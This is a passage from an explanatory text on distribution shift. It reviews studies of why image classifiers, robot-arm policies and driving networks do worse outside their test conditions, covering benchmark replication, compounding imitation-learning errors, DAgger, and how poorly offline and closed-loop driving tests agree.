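Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to change nothing at all. They made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. The new ImageNet photographs came from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, again picked out the pictures that showed the right object. This gave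 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every network did worse on them:

| Network | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on rebuilt test | Drop in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
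| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |

The last two columns rank the networks differently. The best CIFAR-10 network lost the fewest points, but its error rate almost tripled. The increase in error rate matters more to anyone who has to plan for a certain number of failures.

Chance can't explain the drops, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overuse of the old test sets is a more plausible explanation, because developers had been tuning networks on them for years, but the pattern of the drops counts against it. The newest networks, which had the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy. Instead they tended to lose the least, and the new scores plotted against the old ones lie close to a straight line. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have inflated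 every score by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images differ from the old ones in some way.

One difference was how readily people recognised the objects. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as showing the right object. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates. In the first, the average selection frequency was 0.73, and the networks scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the original test. In the second it was 0.85, and they scored 3.2 points lower. In the third it was 0.93, and they scored 2.1 points higher. All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same website, so the way the pictures were chosen changed the average score by about 14 points.

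The original test images had a measured selection frequency of 0.71, so the first new set, at 0.73, should have been slightly easier, not harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this discrepancy to the small number of workers, about ten, who judged each picture.

Suppose that 90% of all workers would pick a clear picture and 60% would pick a doubtful one. Suppose also that 80% of pictures straight from Flickr are doubtful, compared with only 20% of ImageNet's, which have already been through one selection. If ten workers see a picture, the probability that exactly eight pick it is 19% for a clear picture and 12% for a doubtful one. A Flickr picture with eight votes is therefore still probably a doubtful one that received more votes than expected, and on average 69% of all workers would pick such a picture. For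 an ImageNet picture with eight votes, the average is 86%. Matching a new set from Flickr to ImageNet by vote count therefore produces a harder set, even though the recorded votes are the same.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The true average selection frequencies were about 85% for the original images and 81% for the new ones. After correcting for this, they estimated that the difference in selection frequency accounted for 8.1 of the 11.7 points that networks had lost, leaving 3.6 points unexplained, give or take 1.5. They also repeated the original matching with votes from five workers instead of ten. The accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

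The networks did make those extra errors, but the correction changes the explanation for them. In the terms of the earlier formula, with the images sorted by how easily people recognise them, most of the drop is a change of mix towards hard images, and only about a third remains as a change within conditions. Recht and colleagues tried to copy P and had the original instructions, but their copy still differed enough to account for about eight points of the drop. A second research group discovered the mismatch.

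### ObjectNet and familiar objects in odd positions

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed some of the regularities that networks can exploit. In ImageNet, for example, chairs mostly stand upright in rooms and are usually photographed from the front. Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned each object's orientation, background and camera position. The 50,000 images cover 313 classes, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The shared classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so the choice of classes explains little of the drop.

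Differences in framing explain part of the gap. An ImageNet picture usually shows one object close up, whereas an ObjectNet picture may show a kitchen counter with a dozen objects on it, only one of them labelled. A network that answers "toaster" when the label is "banana" may have recognised a toaster that is also in the picture. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes. This raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the figures Barbu and colleagues had published. The gain was 20 to 30 points over the results from Borji's own code on the full images, which were lower than the published ones. For bananas, one network's accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

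Even if we credit the networks with a gain of 25 points, a substantial gap remains. Borji also noticed that many of the pictures are hard for people, and that networks tend to struggle with the same ones. So the original gap of 40 to 45 points combines at least three things: the unfamiliar positions and backgrounds that the dataset was built to test, clutter that makes the question ambiguous, and pictures that anyone would fail to recognize. The first applies most directly to a robot, which can't control how the objects around it are placed.

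### ImageNet-C and artificial distortion

Both of these comparisons use different pictures for the two tests. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures the effect of distorting the same pictures. Its dataset, ImageNet-C, on which Schneider and colleagues tested re-estimated averages, adds computer-generated distortions such as fog but leaves the objects, backgrounds and labels the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from the distortion.

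Their usual measure compares each network with AlexNet. For a distortion c at severity s, let E(s,c) be a network's error rate. The network's corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s,c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s,c),

and the average over the 15 distortions, times 100, is the corruption score mentioned earlier. ResNet-50's 76.7 looks like progress on AlexNet's 100, but most of it is progress on clear pictures. ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% on clear photographs and, by Schneider and colleagues' figure, 60.8% on distorted ones, an increase of 37 points. AlexNet started at 43.5%. A score of 76.7 for ResNet-50 implies that AlexNet was wrong on roughly 79% of distorted images, which is an increase of about 36 points. Years of better design had lowered both error rates and left the distance between them where it was. Hendrycks and Dietterich's own measure of the decline even suggests that resistance to distortion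 had slightly worsened.

Part of the loss is unavoidable, because noise at the highest severity destroys some of the information in the picture and no classifier could recover it. Borji reports that Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial distortions did little to predict robustness to natural shifts. Good results on computer-generated fog are therefore weak evidence that a network can handle real fog.

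### Field data, and shifts that cost nothing

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues' *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets from people who had encountered this problem in their work. One has 203,029 photographs of wild animals from 323 automatic cameras, and a network must recognise species in pictures from cameras that were not used in training. Another has tissue slides from five hospitals. In each case, ordinarily trained networks did substantially worse on data from new cameras, hospitals or regions, and existing methods for training more robust networks did not remove the gap.

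In one of the datasets, a network classifies land use in satellite images, and the training images come from earlier years than the test images. The network correctly classified 55.3% of the later images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Both regions were in the training data, so an operator who moved from the Americas to Africa would lose 22.5 percentage points of accuracy from the change in the mix of regions alone. We can't tell from these two figures why accuracy is lower in Africa. The network may have had fewer African images to learn from, or land use there may be harder to recognise from above.

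Koh and colleagues wanted a benchmark for methods that prevent performance drops, so they only accepted datasets on which performance dropped. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a shift does harm. They also describe five shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including shifts to product reviews from later years, to reviews of other categories of product, and to street scenes from new places. A car's network may therefore recognise objects in a new city about as well as in the places it was trained on. This finding covers only object recognition in one dataset, BDD100K, and a change of city is milder than a change of season.

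In 2021, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published ACDC, a dataset of 4,006 street images divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. People labelled every pixel as road, person, car and so on, and each image comes with a second picture of the same place in clear daylight. Networks trained only on clear daytime scenes did far worse on the adverse images, and worst at night. Labellers could consult the daylight picture when they could not tell what was in the dark, and they marked the areas where the adverse image alone was not enough to identify what was there. This separates a network's mistakes from the camera's limits, which ImageNet-C can't do.

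### Robot arms in simulation

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Researchers often test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models succeed in more than 95% of attempts. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. The test score therefore measures performance precisely, but only under a very narrow P.

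Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time and measured the success rates of ten models. Five of them illustrate the range:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
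| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

Four of these models score within three points of each other on the unchanged tasks, but between 4% and 60% when the camera is moved. Some of the camera changes are modest, as Fei and colleagues describe them, such as a turn of two degrees, but others move the camera to as much as twice its original distance or up to 75 degrees around the scene. The averages in the table therefore don't show how much a small knock to the camera mount would lower a model's score.

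The second and third rows show how much a wrist camera helps. It moves with the hand, so its picture stays much the same wherever the outside camera is placed. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success rates were close to zero.

A gap of zero can mean that a network copes with a change, or that it never used the input that changed. Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, but on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the arm tended to go for the soup as before. Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour. They replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" and the arm still put the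 salad dressing in the basket, and when they took the bottle away, it reached for where the bottle usually stood. The benchmark paper *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that paraphrased instructions barely affected a policy called ACT but lowered the success rate of π0.5, the successor of π0, by about a fifth on single-arm tasks. Paraphrasing probably had little effect on ACT because ACT ignores the instruction.

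Changes also compound. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with nothing changed, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the changes did their damage independently, we would have

s₁₁/s₀₀ = (s₁₀/s₀₀)(s₀₁/s₀₀).

Multiplying the results of separate tests overestimates how well a model handles two changes at once, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. If one change leaves 80% of the successes and another leaves 75%, multiplying gives an estimate of 60% for both together. Fei and colleagues tested the model with pairs of changes, 2,000 attempts per pair, and found that it consistently did worse than such estimates.

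They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 further simulated runs that included the altered conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose. The camera result shows how much of a gap can disappear when developers know in advance which conditions will change. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the extra runs added the new camera positions to the training data.

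Newer models have narrowed the gap without this help. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy trained only on the standard demonstrations. It succeeded in 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 98.2% of the unchanged tasks. With altered starting poses, the weakest point of many earlier models, it reached 96.2%. These figures come from the policy's developers, who say that new viewpoints and large rearrangements are still a problem. Failures also rise nearly sevenfold, from 1.8% to 12.2%. As with CIFAR-10, a gap that looks small in percentage points can multiply the failures when test scores are close to 100%.

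### Robot arms outside simulation

Simulated tests are only useful here if their results resemble those on hardware. *Colosseum V2* compares simulation and hardware on five tasks. The success rates differ, but the changes that hurt performance more in simulation generally also hurt it more on hardware.

*Where Success Breaks* (2026) describes trials with a real robot arm that had learned each task, such as plugging a connector into a socket, from 50 demonstrations. The researchers changed the tablecloth and background, lit the table from one side at 560 lux instead of 980, and put the objects in random places. With ordinary training, the arm's failures were mostly near misses at the last step. The paper's proposed method largely prevented these. A near miss fails the task completely, though it would hardly count as an error in a perception test, since the network has located the socket to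 within a centimetre or so.

For humanoid robots, *HAF-VLA* (2026) compares its own method with π0.5 under five changes. In a task where the robot carries a box to a table, moving the table by 30 cm lowered π0.5's average score by 30 points to 40.0% and the new method's by 13.3 points to 73.3%. In a task with clothes, starting the robot 20 cm from its usual place lowered π0.5's score by 16.7 points and the new method's by 10. These scores are all multiples of a thirtieth, which suggests a small number of trials, so the difference between 10 and 16.7 may mean little, but π0.5's 30-point drop is harder to attribute to chance.

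### Does large-scale pretraining remove the gap?

Most of the image networks discussed so far learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million or so training photographs. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI published CLIP, a network that had learned to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. It can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting description, without any training on ImageNet. They compared it with a standard ResNet-101 that had exactly the same accuracy on ImageNet:

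| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A (ResNet-50's failures) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

CLIP closed half of the gap on the rebuilt test and nearly all of it on ObjectNet. This showed that a network can lose less accuracy in unfamiliar conditions than earlier networks did, so any claim that networks must lose 40 points on ObjectNet is out of date.

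The disagreement is about what the gaps mean. ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet, so ObjectNet is new to it. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include plenty of overturned chairs. By the definition used here, its P is the web, and ObjectNet may be closer to P than ImageNet's tidy photographs are. CLIP might then have the same weakness as any other network, and the tests would no longer measure it.

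In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separately tested several differences between CLIP and older networks: the amount of data, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text in classification and the loss function. Only the variety of the data had much effect on robustness. In one experiment, they retrieved the original captions of ImageNet photographs from Flickr and used CLIP's method to train a network on the photographs and captions. It was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet network of the same accuracy.

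The data is responsible, but the network may either have seen the test conditions before or have learned something more general from the variety. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) removed the pictures most similar to the test sets from a web collection, until the rest was no more similar to them than ImageNet is. A CLIP network trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but still performed well overall, which counts against familiarity alone as the explanation. A second paper from the group that year, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted web pictures by style and trained networks only on photographs. These networks lost much of CLIP's advantage on drawings and other renditions. The two results fit together if web data teaches a network to cope with new photographs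 in general but not with a style that is missing from the data altogether. The second result is more worrying for a robot, because it may meet conditions that its training data lacks.

The newest evidence that more pretraining does not solve the problem comes from *Stranger Things* (2026), which tests whether networks recognise objects that appear without their usual neighbours. It compares three generations of DINO, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. The researchers left each pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. The gap between usual and unusual surroundings was 19.3 points for the first generation, 21.5 for the second and 23.9 for the third, which had learned from about 1.7 billion images. The generations differ in more than their data, so the extra data may not have caused the increase, but it did not close the gap. To reduce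 the classifier's reliance on surroundings, the researchers pasted objects into other scenes during its training, which cut the third generation's gap to 6.0 points. When they retrained the whole network this way, the gap disappeared.

The evidence from robotics is more limited. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0 succeeded in 53.6% of LIBERO-Plus tasks and π0.5 in 84.6%. π0.5 had more varied training data but is also a larger model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the data alone. The same paper compares two small policies that each use a pretrained vision-language model with fixed weights. One scored 18.3 points higher, which the paper attributes to how the policy receives the pretrained model's output. ΔWAM scored 87.8% without large-scale pretraining on robot data, so a high score does not require such pretraining.

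By contrast, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's model, trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, beat the strongest competitor by 6.0 points on unfamiliar object categories and by 15.2 on unfamiliar textures. These are the company's own results, and a comparison with other companies' models can't isolate the effect of the data. *MESA* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by pairing tasks in familiar conditions with matching tasks in new ones. Most policies did worse in the new conditions. Those that retained more of their vision-language model's spatial knowledge seemed to perform better in new layouts, while new objects hurt all policies to a more similar degree. Pretraining may help with one kind of shift and do little for another, which would explain why researchers who test different shifts reach opposite conclusions.

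### Gradual or sudden failure

The size of a performance drop is hard to predict from how different the new data looks to a person. Networks scored 12 points lower on pictures that a careful observer could not tell apart from ImageNet's, but lost almost nothing on street scenes from other places. UniVLA lost 15 points when the walls and table changed, and 91 when the camera moved. The drop depends on whether the change affects something the network relies on, and developers often learn what that is only when the network fails.

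The measurements also disagree about how performance declines as a change gets larger. In *Colosseum V2*, π0.5 did steadily worse on two-armed tasks as the instruction moved away from the training data. Its success rate fell, relative to normal, by 63.6% with a paraphrase, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with the instruction for another task and 91.2% with random words. Performance in LIBERO-Plus also falls step by step over five levels of difficulty, but this is weaker evidence because Fei and colleagues assigned tasks to levels by how often four models had failed at them, so the curves had to slope downwards.

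Zhou and colleagues moved an object away from its usual place a little at a time and found that success rates dropped suddenly. OpenVLA and π0 could handle shifts of up to 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, but beyond that their success rates fell to zero. π0.5 could handle shifts of up to about 0.4. This also explains most of an apparent contradiction with LIBERO-Plus, where π0 still succeeded in 70% of tasks with a changed layout. That figure includes tasks in which Fei and colleagues only added other objects to the table, which mostly didn't affect π0.

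Both patterns can have the same cause. An arm that repeats a memorised movement will succeed as long as the object is still between its fingers when they close, and fail at every distance beyond that. Suppose that ten tasks tolerate displacements of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 cm. Each task fails suddenly, but the average success rate falls by only ten points for every 2 cm. A benchmark that averages over thousands of images or tasks will nearly always produce a smooth curve. But the operator of a robot with one job depends on a single task. If the robot still works after the object has moved 5 cm, the operator might conclude from a smooth curve that moving it slightly further would do little harm, when this robot may fail every time beyond 6 cm.

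## Why can a robot's own behaviour widen the gap?

A test set is a fixed list of inputs, so the network's answer to one image has no effect on the next, and a wrong answer counts as only one error. A robot operates in a closed loop, where the network's outputs move the robot and its new position determines what the camera sees next. If a delivery robot steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the pavement from slightly further left.

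The runtime distribution Q therefore depends partly on the network. Suppose developers record a skilled operator driving the robot along the middle of the pavement, then train a network to imitate the steering. Nearly all the pictures in both the training and test sets show the view from the middle. A small steering error takes the robot towards the kerb, where the network has little training data and is more likely to make another error. This can happen in the same street and weather as the test. Two networks with the same test score can also receive different runtime data, because their different mistakes take the robot to different places.

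### One mistake that leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out a limit on the harm this can do when a policy imitates an expert. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the robot observes. In the situations that the expert's own driving produces, the policy picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of e per step, which a test on recorded driving estimates. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²e.

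To see why, let e_t be the error rate at step t. Until the policy makes its first error, it is in the same situations as the expert, so the probability that the first error comes at step t is at most e_t. After that, the policy may be in situations that the test never covered, and it could make an error at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding up e_t × T over all the steps gives Te × T, or T²e. If each error affected only its own step, the total would be Te.

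With e = 0.001 and T = 500, Te is half a mistake per run, while T²e is 250, or half of all the steps. T²e is a worst-case bound, and a policy reaches it only by failing in an unusual way. For example, it could choose wrongly half the time at the first step and never again on the expert's path, an average of 0.001 mistakes per step. Half of the runs would then go wrong at the first step and stay wrong. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the run, and the robot still never recovers, 39% of runs contain an error and the expected number of bad steps is about 107. That is still more than 200 times the number you would predict from the test score by treating the steps as separate. For a robot that does recover, the bound may be far too high.

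### Labels for the states the robot reaches

More recordings of the expert do not fix this, because the expert keeps to the middle of the pavement in those too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers first train a policy on the expert's driving. They then let this policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and have the expert give the right action for each. They add these examples to the old ones, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

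The benefit depends on how well the expert can recover from a wrong action. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let e now be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The extra cost is then at most uTe, which is proportional to T. If a wrong action adds at most five steps, the bound is 5 × 500 × 0.001 = 2.5 instead of 250. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy with roughly this guarantee after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

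The comparison between 2.5 and 250 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates are different quantities. DAgger's policy must also handle the edge of the pavement, which makes its task harder, so its e may be higher. And if a single wrong action can send the robot down a flight of stairs, u may be as large as T, and the result is T²e again.

They tested the method on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple controller learned to imitate it from the game's images. When the controller learned only from the person's laps, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because most laps were very similar and the controller did not learn from them how to recover. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario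 Bros., a controller trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data did not include the view from right in front of one.

The same paper describes a task with much weaker feedback, in which a program reads handwritten words one letter at a time and uses its guess for each letter to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy on this task only from 83.6% to 85.5%. Failure did no harm in either game, since a fallen kart went back to the middle of the track. To collect the data on a physical robot, developers have to risk letting an unfinished policy drive, or have the expert share the controls.

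### Deviations that shrink and deviations that grow

Counting mistakes makes sense for choices such as left or right. A steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so by that count nearly every step would be a mistake. What matters is how far the robot strays. In a simple model, let d_t be its distance from the intended path at step t. At each step the network adds an error b, and the robot's response multiplies the existing deviation by a:

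d_{t+1} = a d_t + b.

Suppose b is 1 mm, always in the same direction, and the run lasts 500 steps:

| a | Effect on an existing deviation | Deviation after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Removes a tenth of it at each step | 10 mm |
| 1 | Leaves it as it is | 500 mm |
| 1.01 | Increases it by 1% at each step | 14 m |

A test on recordings from the middle of the path measures b, which is the same in all three rows. In the first row, feedback corrects the errors almost as fast as the network makes them, so the offline score is too pessimistic. Anyone who added up 500 errors of 1 mm would predict a deviation of half a metre and reject the robot, although it stays within a centimetre of its path.

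The value of a depends partly on whether the network steers back after drifting, and recordings of an expert who rarely drifts contain little evidence of whether it will. The value may also vary with position. A robot with a = 0.9 near the middle and a above 1 near the kerb could correct small deviations for months, then fail to correct a large one. The robot arms in LIBERO-Plus that failed when they started from an unfamiliar pose may have had this weakness.

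A change in the surroundings can affect both numbers. If fog doubles the error per step, b, to 2 mm and raises the fraction of the deviation left after each correction from 0.9 to 0.98, the deviation settles at 2/0.02 = 100 mm, ten times its previous value.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that deviations can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die away both without control and under the expert's control. In their examples, any smooth, non-random policy that learns only from the expert's data can have a larger error in operation than on that data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The expert's data fit two different systems, and corrections that are right for one make the other unstable. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control signal eventually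 worked better than any of the learned policies.

This too is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also give conditions that avoid it. Ordinary imitation works if the expert's recordings are varied enough and the expert's actions keep the system stable. In the simulation, policies did better with action chunking, which means planning several actions at once and carrying them out before using a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the negative result as the reason to study such changes, since a different learning procedure alone cannot avoid the growth. For discrete choices, Simchowitz and colleagues cite later theory in which a suitable loss function removes the dependence on the length of the run in some settings, so the T² growth is not inevitable there.

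### Errors that come together

The table assumed that every error pointed the same way. If each 1 mm error went left or right at random, the typical deviation after 500 steps with a = 1 would be about 22 mm instead of 500 mm. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) explains that unrelated steering errors may cause only a slight wobble, whereas a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. The average error over a test set can be the same in both cases.

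Detection errors can also cluster. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. But consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in the same light, so whatever caused the first miss is usually still there for the next nine. Fog, for example, can cause all ten. At ten frames per second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

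A detector that misses 80% of pedestrians in fog and about 1.2% otherwise would have the same 2% miss rate if 1% of frames were foggy. If each ten-frame sequence is either all foggy or all clear, and misses within the fog are independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is at least 0.01 × 0.8¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 900. The per-frame score is correct, and the test data included fog, but the score doesn't measure sustained failure. Developers could measure that by counting runs of misses in test sequences, as long as they keep the frames in order.

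Whether clustered errors do more harm than scattered ones depends on how the rest of the system handles errors. Tracking software that stores a pedestrian's recent position can fill in for an isolated miss, so 200 scattered misses may do no harm where 20 runs of ten consecutive misses would. Clustering can make false alarms less harmful. If the car brakes for every imaginary obstacle, 200 scattered alarms cause 200 needless stops, while 20 runs of ten cause only 20.

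### Testing the same networks offline and online

An offline, or open-loop, test compares a network's outputs with recorded answers. In an online, or closed-loop, test, the network drives, usually in a simulator. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks that differed in their training data, design and training method, and tested them both ways in CARLA, a driving simulator. The online test consisted of 25 trips to a set destination. They looked at the half of the networks with the better offline scores, in a town and weather that were not in the training data.

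The usual offline measure, the average squared steering error on images from a forward-facing camera, had a correlation of only 0.39 (ignoring the sign) with the share of trips completed. The correlation was 0.54 when the recordings also included moments when someone deliberately disturbed the steering. Adding images from two cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77. These images resemble what the car would see after turning off course, so they test whether the network would steer back. They add off-course situations to the test data, much as DAgger adds them to the training data. Leaving out the worse half of the networks probably lowered all three correlations, because similar networks are harder to rank.

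Two networks had similar offline errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of its trips. The network that crashed could drive straight for a while, then typically turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A bad turn lasts only a few frames, so it hardly affects the average error.

In the familiar town, however, a network trained without regularisation (techniques meant to stop a network from memorising its examples) completed 92% of its trips, while one trained with strong regularisation completed 76%, even though the first had twice the squared error, 0.0014 against 0.0007. With 25 trips each, the difference is only four trips, but a developer who chose by offline error would have picked the network that drove worse. Codevilla and colleagues also tried an offline measure that adds up errors over consecutive steps, so that a lasting bias counts for more.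 Although such a bias plausibly affects driving, the measure did not improve the correlation with driving performance in their experiment.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared pass-or-fail verdicts instead of rankings. They ran each of three publicly available steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. They chose 2.5 degrees because they calculated that an error of that size would take a car travelling at 30 km/h a metre off centre in 2.7 seconds.

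| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and online tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In almost every disagreement, the network passed offline and then left its lane online. Of the 194 offline passes, 150 were followed by an online failure. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, but the small errors added up and left the car more than 1.5 metres off centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the two cases where a network failed offline but passed online to short roads, which gave the car no time to drift further.

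Of the 76 offline failures, 74 were also online failures, but the networks failed 224 of the 270 online tests (83%), so most offline failures would have coincided with online ones anyway. The comparison also uses average error offline and maximum deviation online. An average can hide a brief, large error, so the two results could disagree even without feedback. The networks were trained on real, sunny roads, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current cars. The disagreement between offline and online results is harder to dismiss, because both tests used the same simulated scenarios. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, in which developers could safely skip the online test, but no rule they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

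### Newer driving systems and better offline scores

Current research systems plan a path several seconds ahead, and a common offline score is the average distance between this path and the one a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published offline results for seven such systems with their scores in the CARLA simulator. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. The seven pairs of figures in its table give a weaker correlation, −0.14. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road, could match the best offline scores on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives.

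A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress towards the destination. Across the eight systems with results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. So offline tests can be much more informative when they measure what matters for driving. Eight systems are a small sample, though, and the same system's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs, nearly the difference between the top two systems.

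The most visible exception was SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because the closed-loop test penalises slow driving. But they also say that the version of the score they used counts slow driving separately, so this explanation is doubtful. They suggest, but did not test, a "snowball effect" in which a car that is slightly slow misses a green light, falls behind and runs out of time.

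NAVSIM has another limit that better scoring cannot remove. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. A car that cuts in too closely may appear safe because the driver behind continues as recorded, when a real driver might brake or swerve. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop tests in general cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

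Offline scores seem more useful for comparing closely related systems. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Waymo, the driverless-car company, which found that within one family of models, closed-loop failures fell predictably as offline loss fell. This relationship did not hold across families with different designs. A developer who enlarges an existing model may therefore learn more from offline scores than a buyer comparing two manufacturers' systems.

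Offline tests of planning can also be too harsh for a reason unrelated to feedback. If the recorded driver waited behind a parked van and the tested system plans to pass it safely, the distance between the two paths counts as an error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the causes of disagreement between the two kinds of test, and recommends using at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react. The second kind also has weaknesses, because its results depend on the simulator's physics and on the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking. Simulated data also differs from the data the car will encounter on real streets.

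## Can the system notice that it has left the conditions it was tested in?

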